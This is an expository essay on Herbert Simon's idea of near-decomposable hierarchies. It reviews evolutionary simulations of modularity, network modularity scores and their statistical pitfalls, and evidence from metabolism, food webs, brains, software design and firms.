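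Some things also grow large without subassemblies. A nylon molecule is a long chain of identical units and is stable at any length, so an interruption doesn't make it start again. Simon treated the chain as a hierarchy with a span of one. That makes his claim harder to test, because a large system that forms quickly without nested parts also counts as a hierarchy.

The story also assumes that an interruption destroys only unfinished work. Hora's completed subassemblies last indefinitely, but many molecules break down before they can combine with others. If finished pieces fall apart before Hora can use them, he has to keep replacing them and loses part of his advantage. People can sometimes preserve finished work, and AI researchers have used a method much like Hora's on a task of a million steps. In chemistry, the advantage depends on how long each intermediate lasts.

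Even if all this holds, the story doesn't show that finished watches are nearly decomposable, because that depends on how their parts interact and the story covers only how they are built. Hora's finished watch may be as tightly coupled as Tempus's, since in either one a jammed gear stops the hands. A subassembly that survives on its own must have fairly strong bonds inside it, which is some reason to expect stronger coupling within subassemblies than between them. But Simon's two propositions depend on how weak the links between subassemblies are, and the story doesn't establish that.

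### From forming quickly to being common

Simon then argued that we see so many hierarchies because, among possible complex forms, they are the ones that have had time to evolve. Faster formation alone doesn't establish this, because how common a kind of system is also depends on how long it lasts and how many different designs of that kind are possible. If staged systems form 2,000 times as often as tangled ones but last a thousandth as long, there will be only twice as many staged systems as tangled ones at any moment. If there are 10,000 workable tangled designs for every staged one, tangled systems will outnumber staged ones five to one, even though each tangled design forms 2,000 times more slowly.

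Reproduction weakens the step further. Simon himself pointed out that a complex system that can copy itself can multiply indefinitely once it has appeared. If Tempus's watches could copy themselves, he would have to finish only one. The watchmaker arithmetic therefore applies most directly to things that do not reproduce, such as molecules, and to the origin of the first organisms. For later organisms, the question is which improve and reproduce fastest.

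We may also overlook complex systems that are not hierarchical, because understanding them would take more memory and calculation than we have. Simon left open how much this accounts for hierarchy seeming common, but thought the faster evolution of hierarchical systems was at least half the explanation. Simulated evolution avoids part of the problem, because researchers have a complete list of the connections in every network that evolves, however tangled it is.

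### Improving a system that already works

Each generation of organisms inherits a working body with small changes, rather than being assembled from loose parts. So in *Near decomposability and the speed of evolution*, Simon put the argument in terms of fitness. He claimed that nearly decomposable organisms gain fitness faster under the usual conditions of mutation, the mixing of parents' genes, and natural selection.

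An invented example shows why this might be so. Suppose one mutation in 100 improves the part of the body it acts on, and each other part it affects has an even chance of being harmed. If mutations affect only one part, one in 100 is useful. If they also affect nine others, an improvement is useful only when none of the nine is harmed, which happens once in 512 cases, so only one mutation in 51,200 is useful.

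Selection, however, acts on whole organisms. A mutation that improves the kidneys will disappear if its carrier dies of a weak heart, however separate the two organs are. An abstract from the ISHPSSB (2001) conference on the history and philosophy of biology described simulations in which selection linked apparently unrelated elements across the entire organism, and concluded that the intuition behind Simon's argument may be misleading. The abstract gives no figures, so we can't tell from it how large this possible weakness is.

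Shpak and colleagues asked whether an evolving population has the fast and slow motion that Ando and Simon described. Genotypes (complete sets of genes) would quickly gather around nearby peaks of fitness and only slowly move from one peak to another. They found that many kinds of population behave this way if mutations are rare enough, but that the condition is hard to meet when parents' genes mix, because mixing can produce offspring far from either parent's peak in a single generation. This limits the use of Simon's theorem for predicting how sexual populations evolve, though it does not contradict his claim about organisms.

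### Goals that change but share subproblems

Early computer simulations gave little support to the idea that evolution favours modules. According to *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* (2009), they almost always produced non-modular designs, which are far more numerous than modular ones and usually perform better. Even when researchers started with a modular design, the modularity soon disappeared, because there are so many ways to link modules that at least one new link nearly always improves performance.

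Kashtan and Alon found in 2005 that changing the goal could reverse this. One of their tasks used an artificial retina with eight pixels, four on each side. Certain patterns on each side count as objects. In one environment, a network has to detect whether there is an object on both sides, and in the other, whether there is an object on at least one side. The subproblems of recognising the left and right objects stay the same, and only the rule for combining the results changes.

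When the goal kept switching between such problems, the networks evolved modules and adapted quickly to each switch. Networks evolved under a fixed goal were not modular and adapted more slowly. Kashtan and Alon suggested that repeated switching moves the population to a region where good solutions to both problems lie close together, and that the networks there are modular. A network that recognises the two objects separately needs to change only its final step when the goal switches.

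This result fits Simon's view that modular systems adapt faster, but it depends on the environment changing in a particular way. *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills* notes that the effect appears only at certain rates of change and fails in some types of network, and that nobody knows how many natural environments keep their subproblems while changing the overall problem. Change alone is not enough to increase modularity. In *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* (2015), which simulated hosts and parasites, the targets alternated but modularity did not increase for any combination of settings. It still did not increase when only half of the relevant genes took part in the contest.

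### Links that cost something

In a living body, connections take material and energy, and signals take time to travel along them. Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, tested whether the pressure to limit wiring could produce modules by itself. They used the same retina task with a fixed goal and ran 50 trials in which only correct answers counted towards fitness. In another 50, evolution also favoured networks with shorter total wiring, though wiring length counted in only a quarter of selection decisions.

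They measured modularity with a score called Q, which compares the number of links inside groups with the number expected if the links were placed at random. After 25,000 generations, the typical Q was 0.42 with a penalty on links and 0.18 without. The network processed the left and right halves of the retina in separate modules in 56 per cent of the trials with the penalty, and in none of the others. The networks with the penalty also performed better, with the median one answering all 256 possible patterns correctly, compared with 98 per cent for the median network without it.

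Clune and colleagues then moved networks that performed perfectly to the environment with the other combining rule. When the rule changed from "both sides" to "either side", the typical network that had evolved with a penalty for connections took 3 generations to adapt, while the typical network that had evolved without one took 65. When the rule changed in the opposite direction, they took 12 and about 222 generations, respectively.

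Simon argued that near-decomposability is common because it speeds up evolution. In the experiment by Clune and colleagues, modules appeared because selection penalised links, and faster adaptation was a side effect. This avoids a difficulty with Simon's account, because the ability to adapt quickly helps a lineage only later, when conditions change, whereas shorter wiring saves energy immediately. They also found networks that performed perfectly at every level of modularity, which helps to explain why selection for performance alone did not produce modules.

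The speed advantage may have other causes. The networks evolved with a connection cost had fewer nodes and links, so evolution had less to adjust. Both environments also contained the same two subproblems, which suited networks that had already separated them. On another task, which required information from all eight pixels, the networks with a connection cost were still more modular than the others, though less modular than on the retina task. Modules can therefore appear even when a problem cannot be divided, so finding them in a network is weak evidence that its task has separate parts.

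Q also measures less than Simon's definition requires, because it counts links but ignores how strongly they act. Two dense groups joined by a single link will score well even if that link can switch the whole second group on or off, in which case neither group would be independent for long.

### Does hierarchy evolve too?

*The evolutionary origins of hierarchy* (Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues, 2015) extended the experiment to problems with several layers. The main task has eight inputs in four neighbouring pairs. The first step is to determine whether both inputs in each pair are on. The second takes those four results two at a time and determines whether exactly one of each two is true, and the last determines whether both of those answers are true. A network can solve the task layer by layer or combine all the inputs at once, and the researchers rewarded only the final answer.

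They ran 30 trials with a penalty for links and 30 without, each for 25,000 generations with a population of 1,000. Networks that evolved with the penalty scored higher on hierarchy and modularity, reached a solution sooner and solved more of the intermediate problems. In three further experiments, the researchers took networks that solved the original problem perfectly and moved them to a different layered problem, with 900 runs for each type of network. Those that had evolved with the penalty adapted in fewer generations in all three.

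Modularity and hierarchy rose together, so either could have been responsible. Mengistu and colleagues therefore ran trials in which selection favoured low connection costs but penalised modularity. These networks were no more modular than those that evolved without a connection cost, but they were more hierarchical and adapted faster. This is the experiment's best evidence that something other than modularity helps. The cause may simply be that the networks have few links, which the researchers acknowledged might explain some or even all of the advantage.

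Their measure of hierarchy makes that explanation harder to rule out. It is based on how much of the network each node can reach by following links forward, and it is high when some nodes reach far more than others. A star, in which one node links directly to all the rest, gets the highest possible score even though it contains no subsystems. The researchers also generated 20,000 random networks for each possible number of links, and those with little wiring tended to score high on hierarchy even though they hadn't evolved to do anything. The number of intermediate problems a network solves is closer to Simon's idea of parts within parts, and it was higher for networks evolved under a penalty for wiring, even when selection discouraged modules. But every main task in the study was itself layered, so the study leaves open whether hierarchy would evolve on problems without layers.

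### One set of genes with two jobs

Some simulations produce modules even when goals stay fixed and links carry no penalty. In *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity* (2010), the same genes must produce different patterns of activity under different conditions, as they do in different organs of one body. Modules make it easier to add a new pattern while keeping an old one, because changes to one group of genes don't affect the others. This explanation may fit the development of animals and plants better than changing goals do, because a body needs a liver and a lung at the same time.

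*On the role of sparseness in the evolution of modularity* (Espinosa-Soto, 2018) compared this explanation with the idea that modules appear because networks have few links. When selection required a second activity pattern, the average modularity score rose from about −0.2 to 2.5, and it rose more in networks that started with fewer links. Few links and selection for a second pattern therefore seem to increase modularity together, which makes it less likely that costly links are the whole explanation.

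*Emergence and maintenance of functional modules in signaling pathways* (Soyer, 2007) started with a pathway in which two signals acted on two outputs through a single shared receptor. Under constant selection for a separate response to each signal, the pathway readily divided into two. The two halves stayed separate only while mutations that create new interactions between existing proteins were rare. Whether modules last therefore depends on which mutations are common as well as on which designs work best.

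### Modules that nothing selected

*Extinctions in Heterogeneous Environments and the Evolution of Modularity* divides explanations of modularity into those in which modules bring a direct advantage and those in which they are a side effect of how evolution proceeds. Gene duplication is the best-known explanation of the second kind. When a cell copies a gene by mistake, the new protein at first interacts with the same partners as the original. Later mutations remove some of these interactions and add others. If this happens many times, it produces families of related proteins that share many partners, so links cluster even if the clustering doesn't benefit the organism.

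Wang and Zhang (2007), in *In Search of the Biological Significance of Modular Structures in Protein Networks*, simulated a network growing by gene duplication. It became more modular than expected by chance, although the model did not include selection for modularity. They also found that the modules in yeast's protein network hardly correspond to what the proteins do, and proposed that modules in real protein networks might have the same origin as those in the simulation.

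Their simulation shows that clustered links can arise without selection, but not that selection played no part in real organisms. Selection and duplication lead to different predictions. If modules exist because they help an organism do or change particular things, the proteins in a module should tend to share a function, and related species should tend to keep the same modules. Duplication alone would produce clusters without requiring either pattern. It also doesn't determine whether the links between clusters are weak enough for each cluster to settle separately, so clusters that arose this way may not make a system nearly decomposable.

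### Searching with the wrong parts

Firms search for good designs, as evolution does. *The modularity of technology and organisations* (Reinstaller, 2011) surveys research that connects how people solve complex problems with how they divide up technologies and organisations. Management researchers have studied this by simulating searches in which separate teams each try to improve part of a design. Dividing the problem makes the search much faster, but the teams can get stuck on a poor design if they divide it in the wrong place.

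For example, suppose a product has a plug and a socket, and a nut and a bolt, and each of the four pieces comes in an old or a new standard. A matching pair is worth 10 points if both pieces are new and 6 if both are old. A mismatched pair is worth nothing. The product starts with all four pieces old, which scores 12 points, and the best possible design scores 20.

If one team is responsible for the plug and socket and another for the nut and bolt, each can test the four combinations of its own parts, and both teams switch to the new standard. Together they find the best design by testing eight combinations instead of the sixteen possible for the whole product. With ten such pairs and a team for each, they would test 40 combinations instead of more than a million.

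Now one team gets the plug and the nut, and the other gets the socket and the bolt. When the first team tries a new plug, it doesn't fit the old socket, so the score falls to 6. A new nut has the same result, and changing both brings the score to zero. The second team gets the same results, so the product stays at 12 points. The search is as fast as before, and each team correctly concludes that it cannot improve its own part.

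Weak links between the true parts do little harm. If the choice of plug also affects the nut and bolt, but by no more than one point in total, teams with the right division will still end within one point of the best design. This is the design equivalent of Simon's near-decomposability. Trouble arises when the division cuts through a strong link, and managers often do not know where the strong links are. They can look for them by changing one part and recording which others stop working, or by occasionally letting a single team change several parts together.

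Dividing a problem too little slows the search, but dividing it too much can prevent the search from finding the best design. A single team responsible for all four pieces would take longer but would find the best design, whereas four teams with one piece each would be stuck at 12 points. Competition may still reward too much division. If a product involves ten closely linked choices with two options each, a careful firm has 1,024 combinations to test, while a rival that treats the choices as separate can test ten single changes and start selling. If customers buy whichever adequate product appears first, the rival may win with the worse design, and the same could happen in evolution.

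## Measurements of cells, ecosystems and brains

Biologists seldom know how strongly or how quickly the parts of a living system affect one another, so they can rarely test for near-decomposability directly. They usually have a list of which parts interact, such as which molecules take part in the same reaction or which species eat which. Most claims that living systems are modular are therefore based on counting these interactions.

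### Scoring a division

Newman and Girvan introduced the usual score, Q, in 2004, in *Finding and evaluating community structure in networks*. It is the Q that Clune and colleagues applied to their evolved networks, and it has no connection with the matrix Q in Simon and Ando's theorem. For a network that someone has divided into groups, the formula is:

Q = Σ [l/L − (d/2L)²]

The sum runs over the groups. L is the number of links in the whole network, l is the number inside the group, and d is the total degree of the group's nodes, where a node's degree is the number of links it has. The first term is the share of all links that lie inside the group, and the second is the share we would expect if every node kept its degree but the links joined nodes at random.

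Two triangles joined by one link have seven links in all, three of them inside each triangle. The degrees in each triangle add up to seven, because two corners have two links and the third has three. Each triangle contributes 3/7 − (7/14)², or 0.179, so Q is about 0.36. Putting all six corners in one group gives a Q of zero, and moving the corner at one end of the joining link into the other triangle's group gives 0.12. To find modules, a computer searches for the division with the highest Q. Newman and Girvan reported that Q is typically between 0.3 and 0.7 for networks with real groups.

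The unweighted score for the two triangles is 0.36 however strong the joining link is. McDiarmid and Skerman (2025) point out in *Modularity and random graphs* that the definition extends naturally to links of different strengths. If the joining link is ten times as strong as each of the others, the weighted score for the same two groups is −0.125.

Even with the right weights, a high modularity score doesn't imply that groups settle separately. Suppose 100 nodes form a ring, each linked equally strongly to its two neighbours, and the ring is cut into ten segments of ten. Each segment has nine links inside it and a total degree of 20, so Q is 0.8. But heat would pass between neighbouring segments as easily as within them. No segment would reach its own temperature before its neighbours affected it, so the ring has no parts in Simon's sense. *Communities and bottlenecks* (2012) finds high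 scores for a wider class of networks, those that branch like trees.

### Networks without groups

Random networks can also score well. Guimerà, Sales-Pardo and Amaral, in *Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks*, considered a network of 200 nodes where each pair had a two per cent chance of a link. If we split the nodes into seven equal groups at random, each group should contain about eight links. But there are so many ways to split 200 nodes that some split will typically have about 36 links in every group. That split has a Q of roughly 0.49, well inside the range that researchers take as a sign of real groups.

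The number of links per node largely determines how high a random network scores, and McDiarmid and Skerman set out the proofs. If nodes have one link or fewer on average, the best Q approaches 1 as the network grows, because the network breaks into many small pieces. With more links per node, the best Q declines. A recent bound puts it below 3.06 divided by the square root of the average degree, so a large random network with 100 links per node will almost certainly score less than 0.31. Most biological networks are sparse, so they fall in the range where chance alone produces high scores.

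A score is therefore informative only when compared with that of a null model, a randomised network that shares some basic features with the real one. Researchers usually make one by swapping the ends of two links at a time, which preserves every node's degree. They must then search the shuffled network for its own best division and compare that with the real network's best. An arbitrary division is the wrong baseline because, as McDiarmid and Skerman show, it scores below zero on average in any network. The highest Q also usually rises with network size, so *Quality functions in community detection* (2007) warns against comparing scores between networks of very different sizes.

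Peixoto (2021), in *Modularity maximization considered harmful*, compared 263 real networks with shuffled versions that had no groups to find. The number of groups that the search found in each real network closely tracked the number it found in the shuffled version. Peixoto recommends fitting a stochastic block model instead, in which the chance of a link between two nodes depends on which groups they belong to. The fitting procedure adds a group only if the data justify it. *Local network growth* (2026) combines this with Infomap, a method that looks for places where a random walker gets trapped, on the grounds that neither reports groups in a truly random network. Peixoto disagrees about Infomap and says it also tends to find too many groups.

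Searching for the highest Q can also miss real groups. In *Resolution limit in community detection*, Fortunato and Barthélemy describe a ring of 30 clusters, each made of five nodes that all link to one another, with a single link between neighbouring clusters. Treating every cluster as a group gives a Q of 0.876, but merging them in pairs gives 0.888, so a perfect search returns 15 groups instead of 30. This happens because the random expectation in the formula depends on the size of the whole network. In a large enough network, even one link between two small clusters is more than chance predicts, so joining them raises the score. Fortunato and Barthélemy also found nine groups in yeast's gene regulation network, and 57 smaller ones inside them. This suggests hierarchy, but it also means that the best-scoring division may not be the biologically important one.

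### Metabolism

Researchers have often tested ideas about hierarchy on metabolism, the reactions by which cells process food. In a metabolic network, the nodes are molecules, and links join molecules that take part in the same reaction. *Hierarchical organization of modularity in metabolic networks* (Ravasz, Somera and colleagues, 2002) examined the networks of 43 organisms. It measured each molecule's clustering coefficient, the fraction of pairs of its neighbours that are themselves linked. The average was about ten times what the researchers expected in a network of similar size that grew by a standard random process, which suggests that the molecules form many tight groups. But a few molecules react with so many others that they connect the whole network.

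Ravasz and colleagues proposed that small modules combine into larger, looser ones. In their model, four linked nodes form a module, three copies of the module attach to the original's central node, and the whole pattern then repeats. The central node has 13 links and a clustering coefficient of 2/13 in the 16-node network, and 40 links and a coefficient of 2/40 in the 64-node network. The coefficient falls in inverse proportion to the number of links. They found roughly the same decline in all 43 organisms and took it as direct evidence of hierarchy.

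*Revisiting the variation of clustering coefficient of biological networks* (Hao, Ren and Li, 2012) explains the decline more simply, as the effect of a few very common molecules, such as water and ATP, which carries energy around the cell. Hao and colleagues shuffled the links of the same networks without changing how many each node had, and the decline remained. The largest hub in the network of the bacterium *E. coli* has 253 links. For its neighbours to be as clustered as average, they would need 6,694 links among themselves, but the entire network has only 2,409, so the hub's coefficient must be low however the other links are arranged. When Hao and colleagues removed 21 of the common molecules, the decline disappeared. They also produced the decline in a random network of 10,000 nodes by adding just two hubs with 2,000 links each.

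This undermines the evidence for nested levels but leaves some evidence for modules, because molecules with few links were still more clustered in the real networks than in the shuffled ones. *Modular co-evolution of metabolic networks* (2007) reports a modularity score (Q) of 0.8868 for human metabolism, against an average of 0.7804 for 50 rewired versions. The gap is 19 standard deviations, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. But the rewired networks reach 88 per cent of the human score, so most of the score does not depend on how human metabolism is arranged.

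Rewiring may overstate the difference. A reaction with two inputs and two outputs becomes a closed loop of four links when each input is linked to each output. Rewiring breaks up such loops, so the real network looks more clustered than the random one partly because of how the researchers drew it. *Metabolic network modularity arising from simple growth processes* (2012) describes this problem and largely avoids it by tracing atoms through reactions, after which about 96 per cent of reactions have a single input or output.

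Rewired networks also contain chemically impossible reactions. *Atmospheric reaction systems as null-models to identify structural traces of evolution* (2011) therefore compared metabolism with reactions in planetary atmospheres, which follow the laws of chemistry but did not evolve by natural selection. Metabolism had a more complex modular organisation, "but not much more". The researchers concluded that the chemical properties of molecules shape these networks more than selection does, though they cautioned that the data were crude.

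Samal, Wagner and Martin (2011), in *Environmental versatility promotes modularity in genome-scale metabolic networks*, came closer to Simon's definition by basing modules on coupling. They grouped reactions into a module only if their rates must rise and fall together. They then compared *E. coli* with random reaction networks that could support growth on the same 89 carbon sources. The *E. coli* network was more modular than most of these (P = 0.028) because its modules were larger, not more numerous. Their measure describes steady states, so it doesn't show how quickly a module settles after a disturbance.

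The groups in metabolism partly correspond to what molecules do. Ravasz and colleagues found that molecules of the same chemical class mostly sat on the same branch of the *E. coli* network, although one well-known sequence of reactions crossed between two of their modules. In the human network, modules also differed in function and evolutionary age. These differences vanished when the researchers shuffled the enzymes but left every link in place, as we would expect if modules matter to the organism. *The Emergence of Modularity in Biological Systems* (2012) reviews a survey of more than 300 bacteria in which network size, environment and the transfer of genes between species influenced modularity. Even bacteria with small networks were highly modular if their surroundings varied a lot, which fits Kashtan and Alon's simulations of changing goals.

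### Food webs

Ecologists have mostly asked whether modules help a community recover from a disturbance. In *Will a Large Complex System Be Stable?* (1972), Robert May modelled a community of S species in which each species affects any other with probability C. The effects are positive or negative at random, with a typical size of σ, and each species on its own would return to its normal numbers at a rate of 1. May showed that a large community will almost certainly recover from small disturbances if σ√(SC) is below 1, and almost certainly won't if it is above 1. If C is 0.1, σ must be below 0.2 for a community of 250 species to recover, and below 0.1 for one of 1,000.

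May suggested that communities would be more stable if their interactions came in blocks, and illustrated this with 12 species. His formula gives little support to the idea for large communities. Dividing 250 species into five isolated blocks of 50, with the same total number of interactions, raises the connectance C within each block from 0.1 to 0.5. The number of species S falls from 250 to 50 per block, so SC stays at 25 and the limit on interaction strength σ doesn't change.

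In *Modularity and stability in ecological communities*, Jacopo Grilli, Tim Rogers and Stefano Allesina (2016) analysed partly divided communities mathematically. They found that modules stabilise a community moderately under some conditions, while the opposite arrangement, with most interactions running between groups, can make it much less stable. For example, suppose two groups of 50 species compete, and each species reduces the growth of every species in its own group by 0.01 and in the other group by 0.03. If every species in the first group rises by one unit and every species in the second falls by one, the growth of a species in the first group drops by 0.5 because its own group has increased, but gains 1.5 because the other group has declined. The net gain of 1 exactly cancels the species' tendency to return to normal, and with any stronger competition the imbalance would grow. If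 we swap the two strengths, the imbalance dies away twice as fast as it would without competition. The benefit of modules therefore depends on what kinds of interaction they contain.

Real food webs only sometimes have clear modules. In *Compartments revealed in food-web structure* (2003), Ann Krause and colleagues found significant groups in three of five food webs. Q is also badly suited to the levels ecologists know best, because it detects only groups whose members are densely linked to each other, as *Community Detection with the Canonical Ensemble* (2026) notes. Plant-eaters, for example, are a natural group because they share a food source and the same kinds of predator, but they seldom eat one another.

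### Disturbing one patch

Researchers can test for weak coupling directly by disturbing one part of a system and seeing how far the effects travel. *Effects of network modularity on the spread of perturbation impact in experimental metapopulations* (Luis Gilarranz and colleagues, 2017) describes such a test with springtails, tiny animals that live in soil. The springtails lived in laboratory habitats made of patches, connected in modules so that animals could move more directly within a module than between modules. The researchers disturbed the population of one patch and tracked the others in and outside its module. The modular layout kept most of the damage within the disturbed patch's module.

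In the researchers' mathematical model of the habitats, more modular networks supported fewer animals in total when nothing disturbed them. Even a small local disturbance offset this disadvantage, because modularity protected most patches from it. This agrees with Simon's claim that parts are nearly independent in the short run, and the evidence is stronger than a count of links because the researchers intervened and measured the response. But they designed the modules, so the experiment doesn't show how often wild habitats are modular. It also concerned damage that spreads by movement between patches, whereas a drought would hit every patch at once, whatever the layout.

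### Brains

Fortunato and Barthélemy analysed the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans* as a network of 306 nerve cells and 2,345 connections. Its highest modularity score (Q) was 0.40, the lowest of the five networks they studied. That score came from dividing the network into four groups, which split further into 15 smaller ones. The main evidence for specialised parts in human brains comes from injuries and imaging.

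In 1957 the surgeon William Scoville and the psychologist Brenda Milner described H.M., a patient from whom Scoville had removed part of both temporal lobes, including much of the hippocampus. H.M. could hardly form lasting memories of new events, but his intelligence scores did not fall, and he later learned to trace shapes in a mirror without remembering that he had practised. People with damage to the left frontal lobe may have the reverse pattern, speaking with great difficulty but still remembering their day. A single patient might lose an ability merely because it is the most demanding one, so such contrasting pairs are important.

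Brain imaging shows similar structure. Nancy Kanwisher and colleagues (1997), in *The Fusiform Face Area*, found a region in 12 of 15 people that responded more to faces than to common objects. Thomas Yeo and colleagues (2011) used scans of 1,000 people at rest to group areas of the cortex whose activity rose and fell together. They found seven networks, or 17 in a finer division.

The neuroscientist Luiz Pessoa argues in *The Entangled Brain* (2022) that these findings do not show that the brain has separate parts for emotion, perception and thought. Regions share a vast number of connections, and most take part in many functions. The amygdala is best known for its role in fear, but it also contributes to attention and to judging what things are worth. In Pessoa's view, mental functions arise from groups of regions that change with the situation, so no region has a fixed job independent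 of the others.

The injuries and Pessoa's argument conflict less than they seem to. H.M.'s case shows that mirror tracing can survive without the hippocampus, so that task is only weakly coupled to it. His case doesn't show that the hippocampus forms memories unaided, just as a car that stops without its fuel pump doesn't show that the pump drives the wheels. A region that serves many functions is also a shared dependency, which can link functions that otherwise have little to do with each other. Pessoa's case is stronger against maps with one function per region than against near-decomposability, because many connections in a dense web may be too weak to matter in a given task.

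Brain imaging is also too slow to show on its own whether each region settles before its neighbours affect it. It tracks blood oxygen, which responds over seconds, while nerve cells signal in milliseconds. Two regions may also look like one unit either because they exchange signals quickly or because both respond to a third region.

### Is the hierarchy in the world or in the observer?

Simon asked whether we understand the world because it is hierarchic, or whether it looks hierarchic because we miss whatever isn't. He illustrated the second possibility with drawing. People asked to draw a face nearly always start with the outline, then add the eyes, nose and mouth, then the details of each. Simon compared this to a topical outline, which can show relations between the main parts and within each part, but not between a detail of one part and a detail of another. Untrained people leave such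 relations out of their drawings, and scientists who organise knowledge in the same way could leave them out of their theories.

The philosopher William Wimsatt compared a piece of granite with a fruit fly in *Complexity and Organization* (1974) to show why it may be wrong to look for a single hierarchy. If we divide the granite by chemical composition, density or electrical conductivity, the boundaries fall in the same places, because they follow the mineral grains. If we divide the fly into organs, cell types or chemical pathways, the boundaries differ. He called a system interactionally complex when strong interactions cross from one description to another. An anatomist and a biochemist may then each divide the fly accurately, but both will miss causes that lie in the other's division.

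Wimsatt also doubted that parts which began as stable subassemblies would stay separable, because selection keeps adjusting them to one another. Mitochondria, which supply our cells with energy, descend from free-living bacteria, but most of their genes have moved to the cell's nucleus and they can no longer live alone. They still have membranes and exchange a limited range of molecules with the rest of the cell, so a defender of Simon can reply that a part that can't survive alone may still be nearly independent over short periods.

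In *Discovering Complexity* (1993), William Bechtel and Robert Richardson treat decomposition as a research strategy that may fail. They describe scientists who assume that a system divides into parts with separate jobs, assign each job to a part, and revise the division when it doesn't work. One of their cases is fermentation. In 1897 Eduard Buchner found that juice pressed from yeast could ferment sugar without living cells, and he credited a single enzyme. His explanation led to experiments that showed it was wrong. Biochemists later identified a chain of about a dozen reactions, linked by molecules such as ATP that some steps use up and others restore.

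Michael Silberstein and Anthony Chemero objected in 2013 that in some systems, such as the brain, interactions are so nonlinear that no revised division into parts will work, and that the mathematics of whole networks explains these systems instead. Bechtel and Adele Abrahamsen had offered a partial answer in their work on the body's daily clock. Researchers identify the clock's molecular parts, then recombine them in a computer model because nobody can work out the feedback between them in their head. This keeps the strategy of dividing a system into parts but gives up some of what Simon promised, because if we can understand the clock only by simulating all its parts together, knowing the parts has not made the calculation much shorter.

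Several kinds of evidence could separate Simon's two readings. If the hierarchy is in the world, methods with different assumptions should find the same boundaries. A researcher could group the parts of a metabolic network by their links, group them again by how reaction rates vary together, and check whether the two groupings agree better than they do in shuffled networks. The effects of disturbing one element should also weaken more at boundaries named in advance than at the edges of arbitrary groups of the same size. Yu and colleagues made a comparison of this kind on their simulated power grid, but biologists would need to make it in living systems that they had not chosen for their obvious parts.

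Better instruments provide another test of whether hierarchy is real. If we see it only because we overlook other links, recording more of a system should reveal strong interactions across the old boundaries, and models that include them should predict much better than models built from separate parts. If the hierarchy is real, most newly recorded links should be weak, and adding them should improve short-run predictions only slightly. In metabolism, the decline in clustering seemed to show nested levels, but comparison with shuffled networks did not support that interpretation. It did support the smaller claim that metabolism is somewhat more modular than expected by chance.

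## Measurements of software, firms and economies

Engineers can choose how to divide a system and try to keep the links between its parts weak, whereas biologists have to discover where a living system divides. Software is a good place to check how well engineers succeed, because an analyst can extract the dependencies between parts from the code. Firms and economies are harder to measure, though email logs and trade statistics show some of the links.

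### Hiding decisions

By the early 1970s, programmers divided large programs into modules, yet many of the programs most notorious for their problems were highly modular. Parnas (1972), in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, blamed the way programmers chose the divisions. His example is a small indexing program that reads lines of text, forms new versions of each line by repeatedly moving the first word to the end, and prints all the versions in alphabetical order.

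Most programmers would give each step its own module, with one to read the lines, one to shift the words, one to sort, one to print and one to control the others. The modules then all work on the same tables in memory. Parnas instead built each module around a decision that might later change, and hid that decision from the other modules. One module stores the lines, for example, and the rest can ask it for the third character of the second word of line five without depending on how it stores them. He called this information hiding, and compared the two designs on five plausible changes:

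| Change | Modules to rewrite if each handles a step | Modules to rewrite if each hides a decision |
|---|---|---|
| Read a different input format | 1 | 1 |
| Stop keeping every line in main memory | all 5 | 1 |
| Pack the characters differently | all 5 | 1 |
| Store the shifted lines in full | 3 | 1 |
| Sort entries only when needed | at least 2 | 1 |

Parnas pointed out that the two designs could produce the same running program. They differ in what each programmer has to know and in how many modules a revision affects. Information hiding therefore weakens the coupling between pieces of design work, but may have little effect on coupling while the program runs. For example, if the storage module returns the wrong characters, the whole index is wrong under either design.

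The method can also slow a program down, because the modules call each other so often. Parnas suggested a tool that would merge the modules before the program ran, by copying the called code into place, so that programmers could still work on them separately.

### Design rules and the value of options

The economists Carliss Baldwin and Kim Clark extended the idea to whole industries in *Design Rules* (2000). Design rules are the few decisions that every module must follow, such as the shape of a plug or the format of a message, while each team is free to decide everything else. One of their main examples is IBM's System/360 family of computers, announced in 1964, whose rules let separate teams design processors, disk drives and printers that worked together.

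Baldwin and Clark valued this freedom as a set of financial options, because a team that redesigns a module can keep whichever version is better. Suppose that redesigning a whole product changes its value by an amount that follows a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 10 points. A firm that must accept or reject the new product as a whole gains 4 points on average. Now suppose the product has 25 independent modules that contribute equally to this variation, so each has a standard deviation of 2 points. The firm then gains an average of 0.8 points per module, or 20 points in total. This is five times as much because the firm can keep the good changes without the bad ones, which would largely cancel them out if it had to take everything together. The average gain grows with the square root of the number of modules.

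*The Impact of Component Modularity on Design Evolution*, by MacCormack, Rusnak and Baldwin, examines whether coupling between components affected how a commercial program changed from version to version. Tightly coupled components were more likely to survive from one version to the next, which suggests that developers found them hard to replace. These components also needed more changes unrelated to new features.

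Designers of a modular product have to settle the design rules before they know what the modules will need. In the product with 25 modules, the advantage disappears if setting the rules and testing the fit subtracts 16 points. Early rules can also exclude better designs. Parnas admitted that in his own index program he had mistakenly specified the order in which the shifting module listed its results, which ruled out a version that would produce them in alphabetical order from the start. He could correct the interface in a small program, but a poor rule may last for decades in an industry where hundreds of firms build to the same interface.

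### How far a change can travel

Engineers use a table called a design structure matrix to see how far a change might spread. A mark shows that the component in the row depends on the component in the column, so if the column's component changes, the row's may have to change too. For example, in a library program with five components, the menu depends on the search tool, the search tool depends on the catalogue, and the catalogue and printing both depend on storage.

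| | Menu | Search | Catalogue | Storage | Printing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Menu** | self | direct | indirect | indirect | |
| **Search** | | self | direct | indirect | |
| **Catalogue** | | | self | direct | |
| **Storage** | | | | self | |
| **Printing** | | | | direct | self |

Propagation cost is the share of cells that contain any entry, so it counts direct dependencies, indirect dependencies and each component's dependence on itself. Here 12 of the 25 cells contain an entry, so the propagation cost is 48 per cent, which means a change to one component could reach, on average, that share of the program.

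Now suppose a programmer lets storage call the search tool to check for duplicates. This adds a fifth direct dependency and creates a loop in which search depends on the catalogue, the catalogue on storage, and storage on search. Five more cells fill up, and the propagation cost rises to 68 per cent. A change to the search tool could previously affect only the menu, but now it can affect every component. Components that all depend on one another, directly or indirectly, form a cyclic group.

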